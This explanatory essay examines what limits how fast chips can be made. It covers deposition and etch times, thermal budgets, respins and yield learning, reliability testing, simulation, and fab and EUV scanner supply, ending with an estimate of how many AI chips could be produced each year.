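Many films in a modern transistor are only a few nanometres thick and must coat every side of a three-dimensional structure evenly. Fabs make the most demanding ones by atomic layer deposition (ALD), which builds up a film in repeated cycles. To grow aluminium oxide, for example, a machine lets in a gas whose molecules contain aluminium. The molecules attach to reactive sites on the surface but not to each other, so the reaction stops when no sites are free. The machine flushes out the surplus gas and lets in water vapour, which turns the attached layer into oxide and creates new reactive sites. After another flush, the cycle starts again.

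Each cycle adds about 0.1 nm, less than a full layer of the oxide, because the bulky molecules block some neighboring sites. A 10 nm film therefore takes 100 cycles. At two seconds per cycle that is just over three minutes, and at ten seconds it is 17 minutes. A furnace full of wafers may need a minute per cycle, because it holds much more gas to replace. The film then takes 100 minutes, but the furnace coats many wafers at once.

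The chemistry is much faster than any of these machines. At a pressure of about a thousandth of an atmosphere, gas molecules strike each surface site hundreds of thousands of times a second. Even if only one collision in 10,000 leads to a reaction, a flat surface fills up in about a tenth of a second. Most of the cycle is spent flushing out the gases, because if the two met they would react in mid-air and leave an uneven film. Some machines avoid the flushing by moving the wafer back and forth between separate gas zones, and can deposit around a nanometre per second. Deep, narrow holes take longer because molecules must bounce to the bottom.

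So the 0.1 nm per cycle is a physical property of the particular pair of gases, while the length of the cycle is mostly a technical limit. Fabs use faster deposition methods for thicker films, where small differences in thickness do less harm.

### Etching: speed, selectivity and damage

Fabs usually remove material by exposing the wafer to a plasma, a gas in which some of the molecules have split into reactive fragments and charged ions. An electric field drives the ions straight down, so they cut vertical walls. More ions, or more energetic ones, cut faster.

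The ions also hit material that is supposed to stay. Selectivity is the etch rate of the target material divided by that of the material next to it. Suppose a fab has to clear a 50 nm film from a thin layer it wants to keep. The film is slightly thicker in some places, so the etch has to run 10% longer than the average thickness requires, which is enough to remove another 5 nm of film. At a selectivity of 10, the layer underneath loses 0.5 nm. If stronger ions reduce the selectivity to 2, it loses 2.5 nm, which could be half the thickness of a transistor's silicon channel. Energetic ions can also knock atoms out of place several nanometres below the surface, and electrons move less easily through damaged silicon.

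Etching also wears away the resist that protects the rest of the wafer. High-NA lithography needs resist films thinner than 30 nm, and according to Tom's Hardware, even thinner films would worsen etch selectivity and shot noise. To work around this, fabs first copy the pattern into a harder film and use that as the mask for the main etch, which adds a deposition step and an etch step.

Atomic layer etching avoids much of the damage. A gas such as chlorine weakens the bonds of the top layer of atoms, and then ions with just enough energy to break those weakened bonds strip the layer off. At 0.5 nm and ten seconds per cycle, removing 20 nm takes almost seven minutes, compared with 12 seconds for an ordinary plasma etch that removes 100 nm a minute. The energy that holds atoms in place sets a physical limit on how hard ions can strike without doing harm. It doesn't determine how long the etch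 takes, because a machine could send more ions at the same low energy or switch gases faster.

### Heating and the thermal budget

Silicon needs small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to control how it conducts. After firing these atoms into the silicon, the fab heats the wafer so they settle into the crystal and the damage heals. But heat also makes them wander. The typical distance is the diffusion length,

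L = √(Dt),

where t is time and D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how readily the atoms move. D rises steeply with temperature. For boron, a common dopant, it is about 1.5 nm² per second at 1,000 °C and 0.004 at 800 °C.

| Temperature | Time | Diffusion length of boron |
|---|---|---|
| 800 °C | 1 hour | 4 nm |
| 1,000 °C | 30 minutes | 52 nm |
| 1,000 °C | 1 second | 1.2 nm |
| 1,300 °C | 1 millisecond | 0.8 nm |

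These distances are for undamaged silicon, and boron moves faster in a crystal that ions have just damaged. The gate of a leading-edge transistor, the part that switches it on and off, is only about 15 nm long, so half an hour at 1,000 °C would ruin it. Every later high-temperature step adds its own Dt, and engineers call the total a chip can tolerate its thermal budget. The budget is tighter still once the metal wiring is in place, because copper and the insulation around it usually have to stay below about 400 °C, where boron hardly moves.

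The thermal budget limits how long a wafer can spend at each temperature, so it favours speed. Short, very hot treatments work better because raising the temperature speeds up the settling of dopants more than their diffusion. Heat also crosses the 0.775 mm thickness of a wafer quickly, in about 7 milliseconds at room temperature and some tens of milliseconds at 1,000 °C, where silicon conducts heat less well. Lamps and lasers can therefore do in seconds or less what once took much longer in a furnace. Furnaces are slow because they heat dozens of wafers together and must do so gradually, or the edges would expand before the centres and warp the wafers.

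The thermal budget slows steps that come after the wiring, because many reactions that deposit a film go faster when hot. A reaction with a typical energy barrier of 1 electronvolt is about 200 times slower at 400 °C than at 700 °C. Fabs get some of that speed back by using a plasma to break up the gas molecules, so the wafer can stay cool.

### Why the steps can't run side by side

Each step treats billions of transistors at once, so fitting more transistors into the same area doesn't necessarily make a chip take longer to process. But the layers mostly have to be built in order. A contact has to connect to an existing transistor, and each layer of wiring rests on a surface that previous steps have filled and polished flat. The hottest steps also have to come first because of the thermal budget.

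Wafer bonding lets manufacturers do some of the processing in parallel. Some flash memory makers build the memory cells on one wafer while they build the control circuits on another, then join the two face to face. A logic chip is harder to split this way because its finest wires are only 20 to 30 nm apart, and bonding machines can't yet align two wafers precisely enough to connect them at that spacing.

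Newer transistor designs add steps to the sequence. Chips need two kinds of transistor, which today sit side by side. Stacking one on top of the other saves area, but the fab has to etch deeper, form each level's electrical contacts separately and insulate the levels from each other. If it adds the upper transistors later, on a second layer of silicon, it also has to make them without overheating the lower ones.

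Backside power delivery, which Intel uses in 18A, moves the wires that supply power to the underside of the chip. The fab finishes the front, bonds it to a second wafer for support, turns the pair over and grinds away nearly all the original silicon. It then prints contacts and thick wires on the back. The front may need fewer or coarser layers without the power wires, so the total number of layers grows by less than the number added on the back.

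### A rough floor

Fabs don't publish how long each step takes, so the ranges below are rough assumptions for one wafer travelling alone through an empty fab, with machines and recipes like today's. They are averages over all layers, since some layers need several films and many need no high-temperature step.

| Work per mask layer | Minutes | What takes most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Coating, exposure, baking and developing | 8–15 | Baking and handling |
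| Deposition | 10–30 | Replacing gases, slow film growth |
| Etching and removing resist | 5–15 | Protecting nearby material |
| Cleaning and polishing | 8–20 | Rinsing, drying, several passes |
| Heating | 1–10 | Warming up and cooling evenly |
| Measurement and loading | 10–20 | Pumping air out, number of points measured |
| Total | 42–110 | |

For 100 layers this comes to 70 to 183 hours, or about three to eight days. Another 20 layers for stacked transistors and backside power would add 0.5 to 1.5 days. The true figure could easily be half or twice as much, because a few long furnace steps or slow measurements could take longer than hundreds of quick steps.

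Three to eight days is far less than the 34 to 48 days that the usual X-factors imply for an empty fab, mainly because fabs count raw process time for a lot of 25 wafers. Leachman told Semiconductor Engineering that a lot spends 45 minutes at the scanner. Ten machine visits of that length add up to 7.5 hours per layer, or 31 days for 100 layers. In *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, jms_embedded divides published cycle times by published X-factors and gets a similar range of 5 to 16 hours per layer. Another contributor to that thread thought that wafers are inside a working machine less than 5% of the time, which would be under six days out of 120. The thread's estimates are anonymous, but they fit the idea that each wafer spends most of the raw process time waiting for the other 24.

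The estimate also makes the 15 days that Rapidus promises for its highest-priority lots look physically possible.

Physical limits account for very little of the three to eight days. Physics determines how many photons a feature must absorb for a given error rate, how far dopants spread at a given temperature, how hard an ion can strike before it damages silicon, and how much film each cycle adds for a given pair of gases. But the times these limits impose are mostly seconds or less. Steps take minutes because machines must also replace gases, pump out chambers, heat wafers evenly and check the results, all of which better machines could do faster. If engineers got every layer down to ten minutes, 100 layers would take about 17 hours. No known physical law rules that out, but nobody has shown that a complete set of such fast steps would produce working chips.

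## Why one pass through the factory is not enough

If a new chip and its manufacturing process both worked at the first attempt, a cycle time of four months would delay a hardware generation by only four months. In practice engineers make some wafers, test them, work out what went wrong, change something and try again. So, roughly,

time to a working generation = number of trials in sequence × time per trial.

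Six 120-day trials take about two years if each depends on the results of the one before. Halving the cycle time would save a year, and so would succeeding after three trials. Running trials in parallel uses more wafers but takes no more time.

### Respins

Engineers find many design mistakes only when the first chips come back from the factory and run real software. They can get around some of these by changing the firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) or by switching off a faulty feature. Fixing the rest requires a respin, which means correcting the design and manufacturing the chip again.

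How long a respin takes depends on which layers change. If a correction only reroutes the wires, which sit above the transistors, the fab can reuse the transistor masks and finish wafers that it set aside before the first wiring layer. Designers prepare for this by scattering spare logic gates across the chip that new wiring can connect. If half of the mask layers are wiring, a wiring-only respin spends about 60 days in the fab instead of 120. A mistake in the transistor layers needs a full pass, which can take close to half a year including new masks and packaging.

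The best-known figures on respins come from a survey that Wilson Research Group runs every two years for Siemens EDA, a supplier of chip design software. In the 2024 survey, only 14% of chip projects achieved first-silicon success, meaning the first version was good enough to go into production, and 75% of projects were late. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) called the 14% figure the lowest in two decades. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives the historical norms as about 30% for first-silicon success and two-thirds for late projects.

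In the newest edition, only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported first-silicon success, down from 14% (Siemens EDA, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, 2026). That is only about 16 of the 320 respondents, but the drop is still too large to put down to chance. A change in who answered may explain part of it, since more of the 2026 respondents worked on processors and AI accelerators. Comparisons with surveys before 2024 are even less reliable, because Siemens EDA stopped recruiting from industry lists that year and turned to a commercial sample provider (Siemens EDA, *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*).

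Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another supplier of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Harry Foster, who leads the survey, doesn't think the data point to a single cause. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that every block of a chip can pass its own checks and the product can still fail, because firmware, power management and real workloads interact in ways nobody tested. AI tools haven't reversed the trend so far. Siemens EDA found that 82.8% of all participants already use AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% have integrated it broadly.

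Wang gives a formula for the effect on the schedule:

expected delivery time = expected time for the first pass + sum over possible respins of (probability × extra delay).

Wang doesn't supply probabilities, so the following ones are only an illustration. Suppose the first silicon arrives after 24 months and each respin adds six. If 95% of projects need one respin and half need a second, the expected time is

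24 + 0.95 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 32.7 months.

If one more month of verification lowers the chance of a second six-month respin from 50% to 20%, it saves 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 months of respin time on average. The project therefore finishes sooner on average, despite the longer design phase. For the same reason, AI tools that help designers finish a month earlier could delay the chip if they let more mistakes through.

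### Defects and yield

A correct design can still produce mostly defective chips on a new process. A stray particle may block part of a pattern, or a single contact may fail to open. The simplest yield model assumes that such defects occur at random across the wafer, averaging D per square centimetre, and that a single defect ruins a chip.

A chip of area A then has AD defects on average. To find the chance that it has none, divide it into n tiny pieces, each with a probability AD/n of containing a defect. All n pieces are clean with probability (1 − AD/n)ⁿ, and as the pieces get smaller this approaches the Poisson yield formula:

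Y = exp(−AD).

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

A standard EUV scanner can print about 8 cm² in one exposure, and the biggest AI dies approach that limit. A phone chip of around 1 cm² can be profitable on a process that still has far too many defects for a die this large, which is one reason phone chips have often come first on a new node. Cutting the defect density from 0.1 to 0.05 per cm² gives about 50% more working large chips from the same number of wafers.

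Actual yields are usually somewhat better than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so several hit the same chip and leave others clean. Designers also include spare cores and memory cells, so a chip with a few broken parts can still be sold.

Foundries rarely publish defect densities, and the yields they do publish mean little without the area of the chip. TSMC's chief executive said in 2026 that A14, a process still in development, had reached a yield of close to 90% on a 256-megabit memory test, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*. If the memory covers 0.1 cm², that yield implies about one defect per cm², and an 8 cm² die would work about once in 5,000 attempts. This estimate is too low for A14, because memory packs its transistors more tightly than most logic and is more easily spoiled. But it shows that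 a process can yield 90% on a small test chip and still be far from ready to make large ones.

### How many rounds fit into a year

Engineers reduce defect density in rounds. They run wafers, test the chips, map the failures, and cut some chips open to look for the cause. Then they change a machine setting, a material or a layout rule and run more wafers. With a cycle time of 120 days, a year allows three full rounds, or between two and three if each diagnosis takes another month.

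Suppose a process starts at 0.8 defects per cm² and each round halves that number. Reaching 0.1 takes three rounds, which is a year at 120 days per round but five months at the 50 days Rapidus is promising. A shorter cycle time is therefore worth more to a company developing a process than to one that only wants its next delivery. INFICON's *Fab Trade-Offs* also says that shorter cycle times should speed up yield learning, but that the link between cycle time and yield is hard to measure.

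Fabs can learn from more than three lots a year because they start new lots before earlier ones finish. If a test lot starts every week, about 17 are in the fab at once and one finishes each week. Engineers can apply a correction to every lot that has not yet reached the faulty step. If the fault is at layer 70 of 100, they can see the result in 36 days from a lot waiting just before that layer. They can also split a lot, using different settings on different wafers, to compare several ideas in one pass. None of this helps much when one fault hides another, because engineers can't start to fix the second until wafers without the first come out.

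A short-loop test avoids most of the wait by sending a wafer through only the steps under study. To learn whether wires are shorting together, for example, a fab can build a layer or two of wiring on a blank wafer and test it electrically. A short loop of ten layers, at 1.2 days per layer, takes 12 days, so a fab can run 30 rounds in a year.

By 1991, Hewlett-Packard had used this method when moving two manufacturing processes to a new fab with larger wafers. *The use of short cycle test chips to accelerate yield learning* (McDaniel, Moursund and colleagues, 1991) reports that defect density fell rapidly and that engineers corrected many problems before they affected full lots. Fabs first used short loops mainly for wiring. *Yield learning and process optimization on 65-nm CMOS technology* describes extending them to the transistor gates, the contacts and the trenches that separate transistors.

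Short loops miss faults caused by interactions between distant steps. A gate that tests well on its own may fail after the heating, polishing and mechanical stress of another 60 layers. Engineers need complete wafers to find such faults, so the full cycle time still limits how fast they can do the last part of the work.

Diagnosis can also delay a round. Semiconductor Engineering's *Complete End-To-End Closed-Loop Product Yield Ramp And Learning*, an article by a software vendor, describes test, design and laboratory teams exchanging data by hand and working through long lists of possible causes. Better software could save time without changing anything in the fab.

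Experience with one node carries over to the next. TSMC's 2 nm process introduced a new type of transistor, yet two quarters before mass production it had fewer defects than the company's 3, 5 and 7 nm processes had at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that mass production began in the last quarter of 2025, and that TSMC said yield was still improving faster than it had at 3 nm. These figures are relative and come from the company selling the process, but they suggest that a more complex node doesn't have to take longer to learn.

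### Reliability qualification

A chip that works when it leaves the fab may fail two years later. Current slowly moves metal atoms along the wires, insulating films break down, and repeated heating and cooling cracks the solder. Customers want evidence that a chip will last for years, and manufacturers get that evidence in weeks by running chips hot.

The calculation uses the Arrhenius equation, which describes how chemical and physical processes speed up with temperature. Each process has an activation energy Eₐ, the energy barrier that atoms must get over for it to happen. An hour at the test temperature causes as much ageing as AF hours in use, where AF is the acceleration factor:

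AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

Temperatures are in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. For use at 55 °C (328 K), a test at 125 °C (398 K) and a typical activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts,

AF = exp[8,121 × (1/328 − 1/398)] ≈ 78.

A six-week test of 1,000 hours therefore simulates about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* uses the same temperatures and activation energy to represent ten years of use.

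According to *Understanding of Long-Term Stability and Acceleration Factor*, a 2019 Texas Instruments presentation by Lis, most modern chips are tested for 300 hours at 150 °C, which causes the same calculated ageing as a longer test at a lower temperature. Taken at face value, the ageing equation would allow tests much shorter than 300 hours.

| Test temperature | Time equivalent to 78,000 hours at 55 °C |
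|---|---|
| 125 °C | 1,000 hours |
| 150 °C | 300 hours |
| 200 °C | 39 hours |
| 250 °C | 8 hours |

The last two rows aren't usable because an accelerated test has to cause the same failures as normal use, only sooner, according to a guideline on NASA's website. Common lead-free solder melts at about 217 °C, and the plastic in many packages softens well below that. Hot transistors also leak more current, which heats them further, until the chip stops working for reasons unrelated to aging. Engineers could test bare silicon at higher temperatures, but they would learn nothing about the package.

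A hotter test also speeds up some kinds of ageing more than others. Govan's *Accelerated Life Testing* gives activation energies of 0.3 to 0.7 electronvolts for the breakdown of insulating oxides and 0.5 to 1.0 for corrosion and the movement of metal atoms. At 0.3 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 125 °C simulate only about 6,500 hours at 55 °C, or nine months. The supposedly equivalent 300 hours at 150 °C simulate half as long. Manufacturers therefore also test oxides at raised voltage, and test solder by repeatedly heating and cooling it. At two cycles an hour, 1,000 cycles take three weeks.

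High-temperature testing speeds up aging less for chips that already run hot in normal use. If an AI processor always runs at 85 °C, the acceleration factor at 125 °C falls from 78 to about 10. Simulating five years of constant use would then take six months at 125 °C, or eight weeks at 150 °C.

Testing more chips helps with only part of the problem. For failures that happen at random, testing 1,000 chips for 100 hours gives as much information as testing 100 chips for 1,000 hours. But if wires start to fail only after the equivalent of five years, a test that simulates one year won't reveal those failures, however many chips it includes.

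Qualification doesn't always add its full length to the schedule. Foundries test the materials of a new process on simple structures long before customers' chips exist, and a company can start volume production while its own tests are still running, though it risks making chips that fail. If they do, engineers may need another pass through the fab, and the six weeks start again.

### Could simulation replace physical trials?

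The need for trials is only a technical limit, since a good enough simulation would remove most of the delays described above.

There are strong reasons to doubt that a model accurate enough to replace trial runs is near. Hundreds of steps interact, so a film that is slightly too thick may do no harm until a later etch fails to clear it. Contamination and drifting machines cause many defects, and a model can't include a leaking valve that nobody knows about. Sensors may not record the signal that would reveal the cause, and then even a perfect analyst would have to run more wafers. Some faults are also too rare to appear in development. One that affects 1 wafer in 1,000 has only about a 2.5% chance of showing up in a lot of 25. Computers can speed up the analysis of each trial, but on this view they can't replace the wafer runs that produce the data.

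In some parts of chipmaking, however, computation already replaces many trials. Light blurs the fine patterns on a mask, so engineers distort the mask in advance to make the printed shapes come out right. They can calculate most of these corrections because the optics are well understood, and they use test chips mainly to calibrate the model and find its errors. Developing the rules for the corrections still takes a lot of expert labour. In *VPEvolve* (2026), a language model edits the rules and checks the effect with a commercial correction tool.

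Virtual fabrication applies the same idea to the structure of the chip. The software builds a three-dimensional model from a layout and a list of process steps, so engineers can see what happens if an etch runs deep or a film comes out thin. Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines and also sells such software, has tried to measure the savings. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Impact of Simulation on the Carbon Footprint of Wafer Fab Equipment* reports that the projects Lam analysed cut emissions by more than 80%, mostly by using fewer wafers. Lam gives a much lower figure, a cumulative reduction of 20% across multiple projects, which it considers conservative. Both figures come from comparing real projects with estimates of what they would have needed without simulation, and neither measures time saved.

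Another way to reduce trials is to choose them better. An etching machine's settings have potentially trillions of combinations, and engineers typically test only about a hundred. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a Lam experiment that turned the search into a game. Players adjusted eleven settings to etch a deep, narrow hole to a specified shape. A simulator stood in for the machine and returned six measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe, or combination of settings, cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

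The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000, and senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones for the same progress. The computer players used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next recipe. They started with no knowledge of etching and beat the best engineer in only 13 of 300 runs. The researchers let one losing run continue, and it cost $739,000.

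Combining the engineer with an algorithm worked much better. The engineer made the rough adjustments and narrowed the range of settings, then an algorithm did the fine-tuning. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000. Handing over too early wasted money on the algorithm's exploration, while handing over too late meant the engineer had already spent too much on fine adjustments, which the algorithms handled better.

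The game measured cost, and the combined strategy may have halved it without saving much time. Engineers tried four recipes per batch on average, so $105,000 would pay for about 21 batches. The algorithms tried one recipe per batch, so $52,000 would pay for up to 26. Kanarik and colleagues also ran the game on a simulator, which they adjusted until it qualitatively matched real etching data. That makes the game fair, but the winning recipes might not work on a real wafer.

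The algorithms lost in 2023 largely because they started with no information about etching, whereas language models start with some relevant knowledge. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both since superseded, on tuning atomic layer deposition in a simulated reactor. The agents had to find how long to let each of two gases into the reactor, and were given no data on the process. They reported success in all but one of the main runs, after an average of 5 to 26 samples depending on the process and starting point. But their answers varied a lot from run to run, and some stopped too early. When a slow process started from very short gas times, the GPT-5 agent's final settings gave an average of 86% of the full growth per cycle. The task was also far easier than Lam's, with two settings instead of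 eleven.

These results support using computers to choose trials and rule out bad ideas, especially in a single step whose physics is well known. They are weak evidence that a fab could skip complete wafer runs, since none involved testing a simulation of the whole sequence. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries currently combines both methods. Its software searches new layouts for patterns that have caused defects before, and engineers correct the process and then check the corrections on wafers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Systematic Yield Issues Now Top Priority At Advanced Nodes*. If better models reduced six full passes to two, the wait would fall from two years to eight months. After that, shortening each pass would save more time than improving the models further, unless the models became good enough to get everything right the first time.

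## How fast factories and their machines can be added

Once its fabs are full, a chipmaker can increase output only by building more fabs or by taking capacity from other products. A large new fab goes through the six stages below, some of which overlap. Owners rarely publish a full breakdown, so the durations are rough estimates.

| Stage | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | The owner gets permission to build and engineers lay out the plant | 3–12 |
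| Shell | Builders lay foundations that suppress vibration, then put up the frame and roof | 6–12 |
| Cleanroom and utilities | Builders install air filters, power, gas lines and purified water | 6–12 |
| Tool installation | Technicians bring in the machines and connect them | 6–12 |
| Qualification | Engineers run test wafers until the results meet the specification | 3–6 |
| Ramp | The fab starts more wafers each month as yield improves | 6–18 |

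TSMC began foundation work on a 1.4 nm fab in central Taiwan in November 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. It plans to complete trial production by the end of 2027, about 26 months later, and to start mass production in 2028. In Arizona, TSMC had finished constructing its second fab by April 2026, Focus Taiwan reported. In October technicians were installing the machines, and the company expected production to begin in the third quarter of 2027, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). The Arizona fab will therefore need at least 15 months to go from a finished building to its first chips for sale, even though it is ahead of schedule.

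Large fabs take a long time to build partly because they require so much work. Semiconductor Digest, using figures from Exyte, a German company that designs and builds fabs, describes a large fab as having a 40,000-square-metre cleanroom with 2,000 machines. Each machine has about 50 connections to pipes, cables and ducts, or 100,000 in all. Construction takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour. If each worker puts in 2,000 hours a year, a site that needs 35 million hours must employ about 11,000 people on average to finish in 19 months, and half as many people would take 38 months.

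### Taiwan and the United States

Journalists usually report that a fab takes 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes these figures to Exyte by way of Semiconductor Digest, which had covered a talk by Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz at an industry conference in early 2025. Blaschitz said that fabs take 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, from permits and design until they can start producing wafers. His Taiwanese example was a single very large fab with an American owner, which took about 20 months.

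Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* gives the 19 months as an average for Taiwan, from permits and design to handover. A builder can hand over a fab before it is ready to produce wafers, so the Taiwanese figure may cover less work than the American one. In that case the real gap is smaller than a factor of two, although Blaschitz said that building in the West takes twice as long. Exyte has helped to build close to 300 fabs and should know how long they take, but it also sells planning software as a remedy for slow construction. It doesn't say how many fabs the averages include.

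The reasons American fabs take longer to build are clearer. Permits take more time, and American crews don't build around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware. A site that works 40 hours a week is idle about three-quarters of the time. Blaschitz considered experience the most important factor. Taiwanese drawings contain half the detail of Western ones because crews who build fabs all the time don't need the rest. None of these is a physical limit, and a country that kept building fabs would presumably get faster.

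Companies can also build cleanrooms before they need them. Exyte estimates that equipment makes up more than 80% of a fab's cost, so an empty building is fairly cheap. Once the cleanroom is finished, production can start after 9 to 18 months of installing and qualifying equipment. Blaschitz recommends building ahead of demand, partly to hire workers before other companies need them, though the owner then risks paying for space that stays empty.

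### TSMC's expansion in 2026

TSMC is now building more fabs at once than ever before. In May 2026 it had 18 fabs and packaging plants under construction or newly begun, five of them for packaging (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Symposium*). In September Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer, put the number at nearly 20, with 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to a Central News Agency report in Newtalk, *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026). Taipei Times (2026) reported 25 fabs and packaging plants from the same event, but the lower number is closer to what TSMC announced in May.

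Hou said that TSMC used to manage only four or five fabs at a time, so it was now building at four to five times its old pace. This refers to the number of sites, and any one fab still takes about as long as before. Even as a measure of total construction it looks too high. Brown reports that the pace in 2025 and 2026 was only twice the average of the previous seven years, when TSMC opened about four fabs a year. Little's law, which links the wafers in a fab to its output, works for building sites too:

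fabs under construction = fabs finished per year × years per fab.

TrendForce reports that TSMC planned to build nine phases of fabs and packaging plants in 2026. If it also finishes nine a year and has 18 sites under way, each takes two years. If it used to build four a year and each took two years, it would have had about eight sites under way, so nearly 20 is about two and a half times as many. Hou's figure of four or five may have left out packaging plants or counted several phases as one fab.

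Demand for chips grew faster than fabs could be built. At the end of 2025, TSMC estimated how much equipment it would have to buy in 2026 to meet its customers' needs. It raised the estimate to 1.5 times the original figure a quarter later, and to 1.9 times by July. A fab started at the time of the first estimate would still have been under construction in July.

Hou said nearly 20 fabs were still not enough. *AI칩 수요폭발 이정도였나…TSMC “공장 20개 짓는데도 턱없이 부족* (도, 2026) reports that one obstacle was a severe shortage of construction workers in Taiwan and the United States. The 13 Taiwanese sites would need more than 140,000 workers if each were as large as Exyte's example and had to be ready in 19 months. Some are smaller, but the estimate shows why TSMC can't simply start another ten. SETN's *半導體大師對談 台積、聯發科曝台灣瓶頸* (2026) adds electricity to the constraints Hou described. In June the head of TSMC had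 said the company lacked talent more than anything else, and had also worried about water, according to AsiaOne's *TSMC boss frets about shortages of talent, water in Taiwan* (2026).

TSMC's suppliers have similar problems. At the September event, the chairman of Unimicron, which makes the substrates under packaged chips, said larger and more complex designs had worsened a shortage. TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) reports that Unimicron gets key tools and materials from small and medium-sized Japanese firms, and Taipei Times adds that these firms are also short of capacity. New suppliers can't relieve the shortage immediately, because a fab has to test their machines and materials before relying on them. TSMC is setting up a test site in Kaohsiung that it expects will make validation 25 to 50% more efficient.

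The shortage had not eased by late November, when DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) reported that demand for advanced capacity still exceeded supply.

### Why EUV machines arrive slowly

TSMC can't use its new leading-edge fabs without EUV scanners, which only ASML sells. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV scanners, excluding High-NA models. It plans to increase that by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and is studying another 30% increase for 2028. Capacity would then reach about 104 if both increases are based on the 2026 figure, or 110 if they compound. ASML plans the same percentage increases for its most advanced scanners that print with 193 nm light, from about 130 in 2026.

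TSMC's forecast of its equipment needs grew by 90% in about half a year, while ASML intends to grow by 30% in a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the forecast covers every kind of machine, but they suggest how far EUV supply could fall behind demand.

ASML depends in turn on Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors. Tom's Hardware reports that Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of these optics and can build the optical columns in just two places, Oberkochen and Wetzlar. ASML says in its annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits how many systems ASML can produce.

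Zeiss is adding about 25,000 square metres of production and related space in Oberkochen and is also building a factory in Wetzlar. It broke ground in Oberkochen in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and staff moved into the first building about four years later, in July 2026. That building contains offices, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026), and Zeiss will hand over the others in stages. Space that Zeiss decides to build now might therefore not be available until around 2030.

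More floor space wouldn't be enough either. Each mirror takes months to make (van Gerven 2026, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*). Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in a March 2026 podcast interview (*Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*) that Zeiss makes only around a thousand a year and probably has fewer than a thousand people working on them, all highly specialised. The scanner's light source comes from San Diego, the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut, and the full supply chain includes more than ten thousand firms. ASML assembles each scanner in the Netherlands, tests it, takes it apart and flies it to the customer, where technicians reassemble and test it again. This takes many months.

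Patel also blames caution. AI companies ask for more chips than Nvidia orders, Nvidia orders more than its suppliers prepare for, and most of the increase has disappeared by the time orders reach Zeiss. In that case, supply could grow faster if suppliers believed the demand would last.

ASML expects to ship over 50% more EUV machines in 2026 than in 2025, which suggests that its supply chain can grow quickly when it prepares to. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that management wants to meet demand by making better use of its existing cleanrooms. Zeiss told Bloomberg that it could expand further if necessary, but van Gerven notes that Zeiss has held up EUV production before. Growth of 30 to 50% a year looks possible for a while, but doubling output within a year would require more trained people, polished mirrors and factory space than now exist.

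### Patel's ceiling on AI chips

Patel used the number of EUV machines to estimate how many AI chips the world could make in 2030. He measured the quantity of chips by the power of the data centre they would fill. Making one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm chips, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm chips and 170,000 wafers of memory.

A 3 nm wafer has about 70 mask layers, 20 of which need EUV. Each of those layers requires one pass through an EUV scanner, so the 3 nm wafers alone need

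55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million passes.

The 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million. (This implies roughly five EUV passes per memory wafer.) Patel assumes that a scanner handles 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time. In a year it completes

75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes.

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 scanners per gigawatt, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Those scanners cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre they make chips for costs about $50 billion.

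He put the number of EUV machines already in use at 250 to 300. ASML would add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more each year until it reached about 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700. So the ceiling is

700 / 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

For comparison, Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about 180 of the 700 machines.

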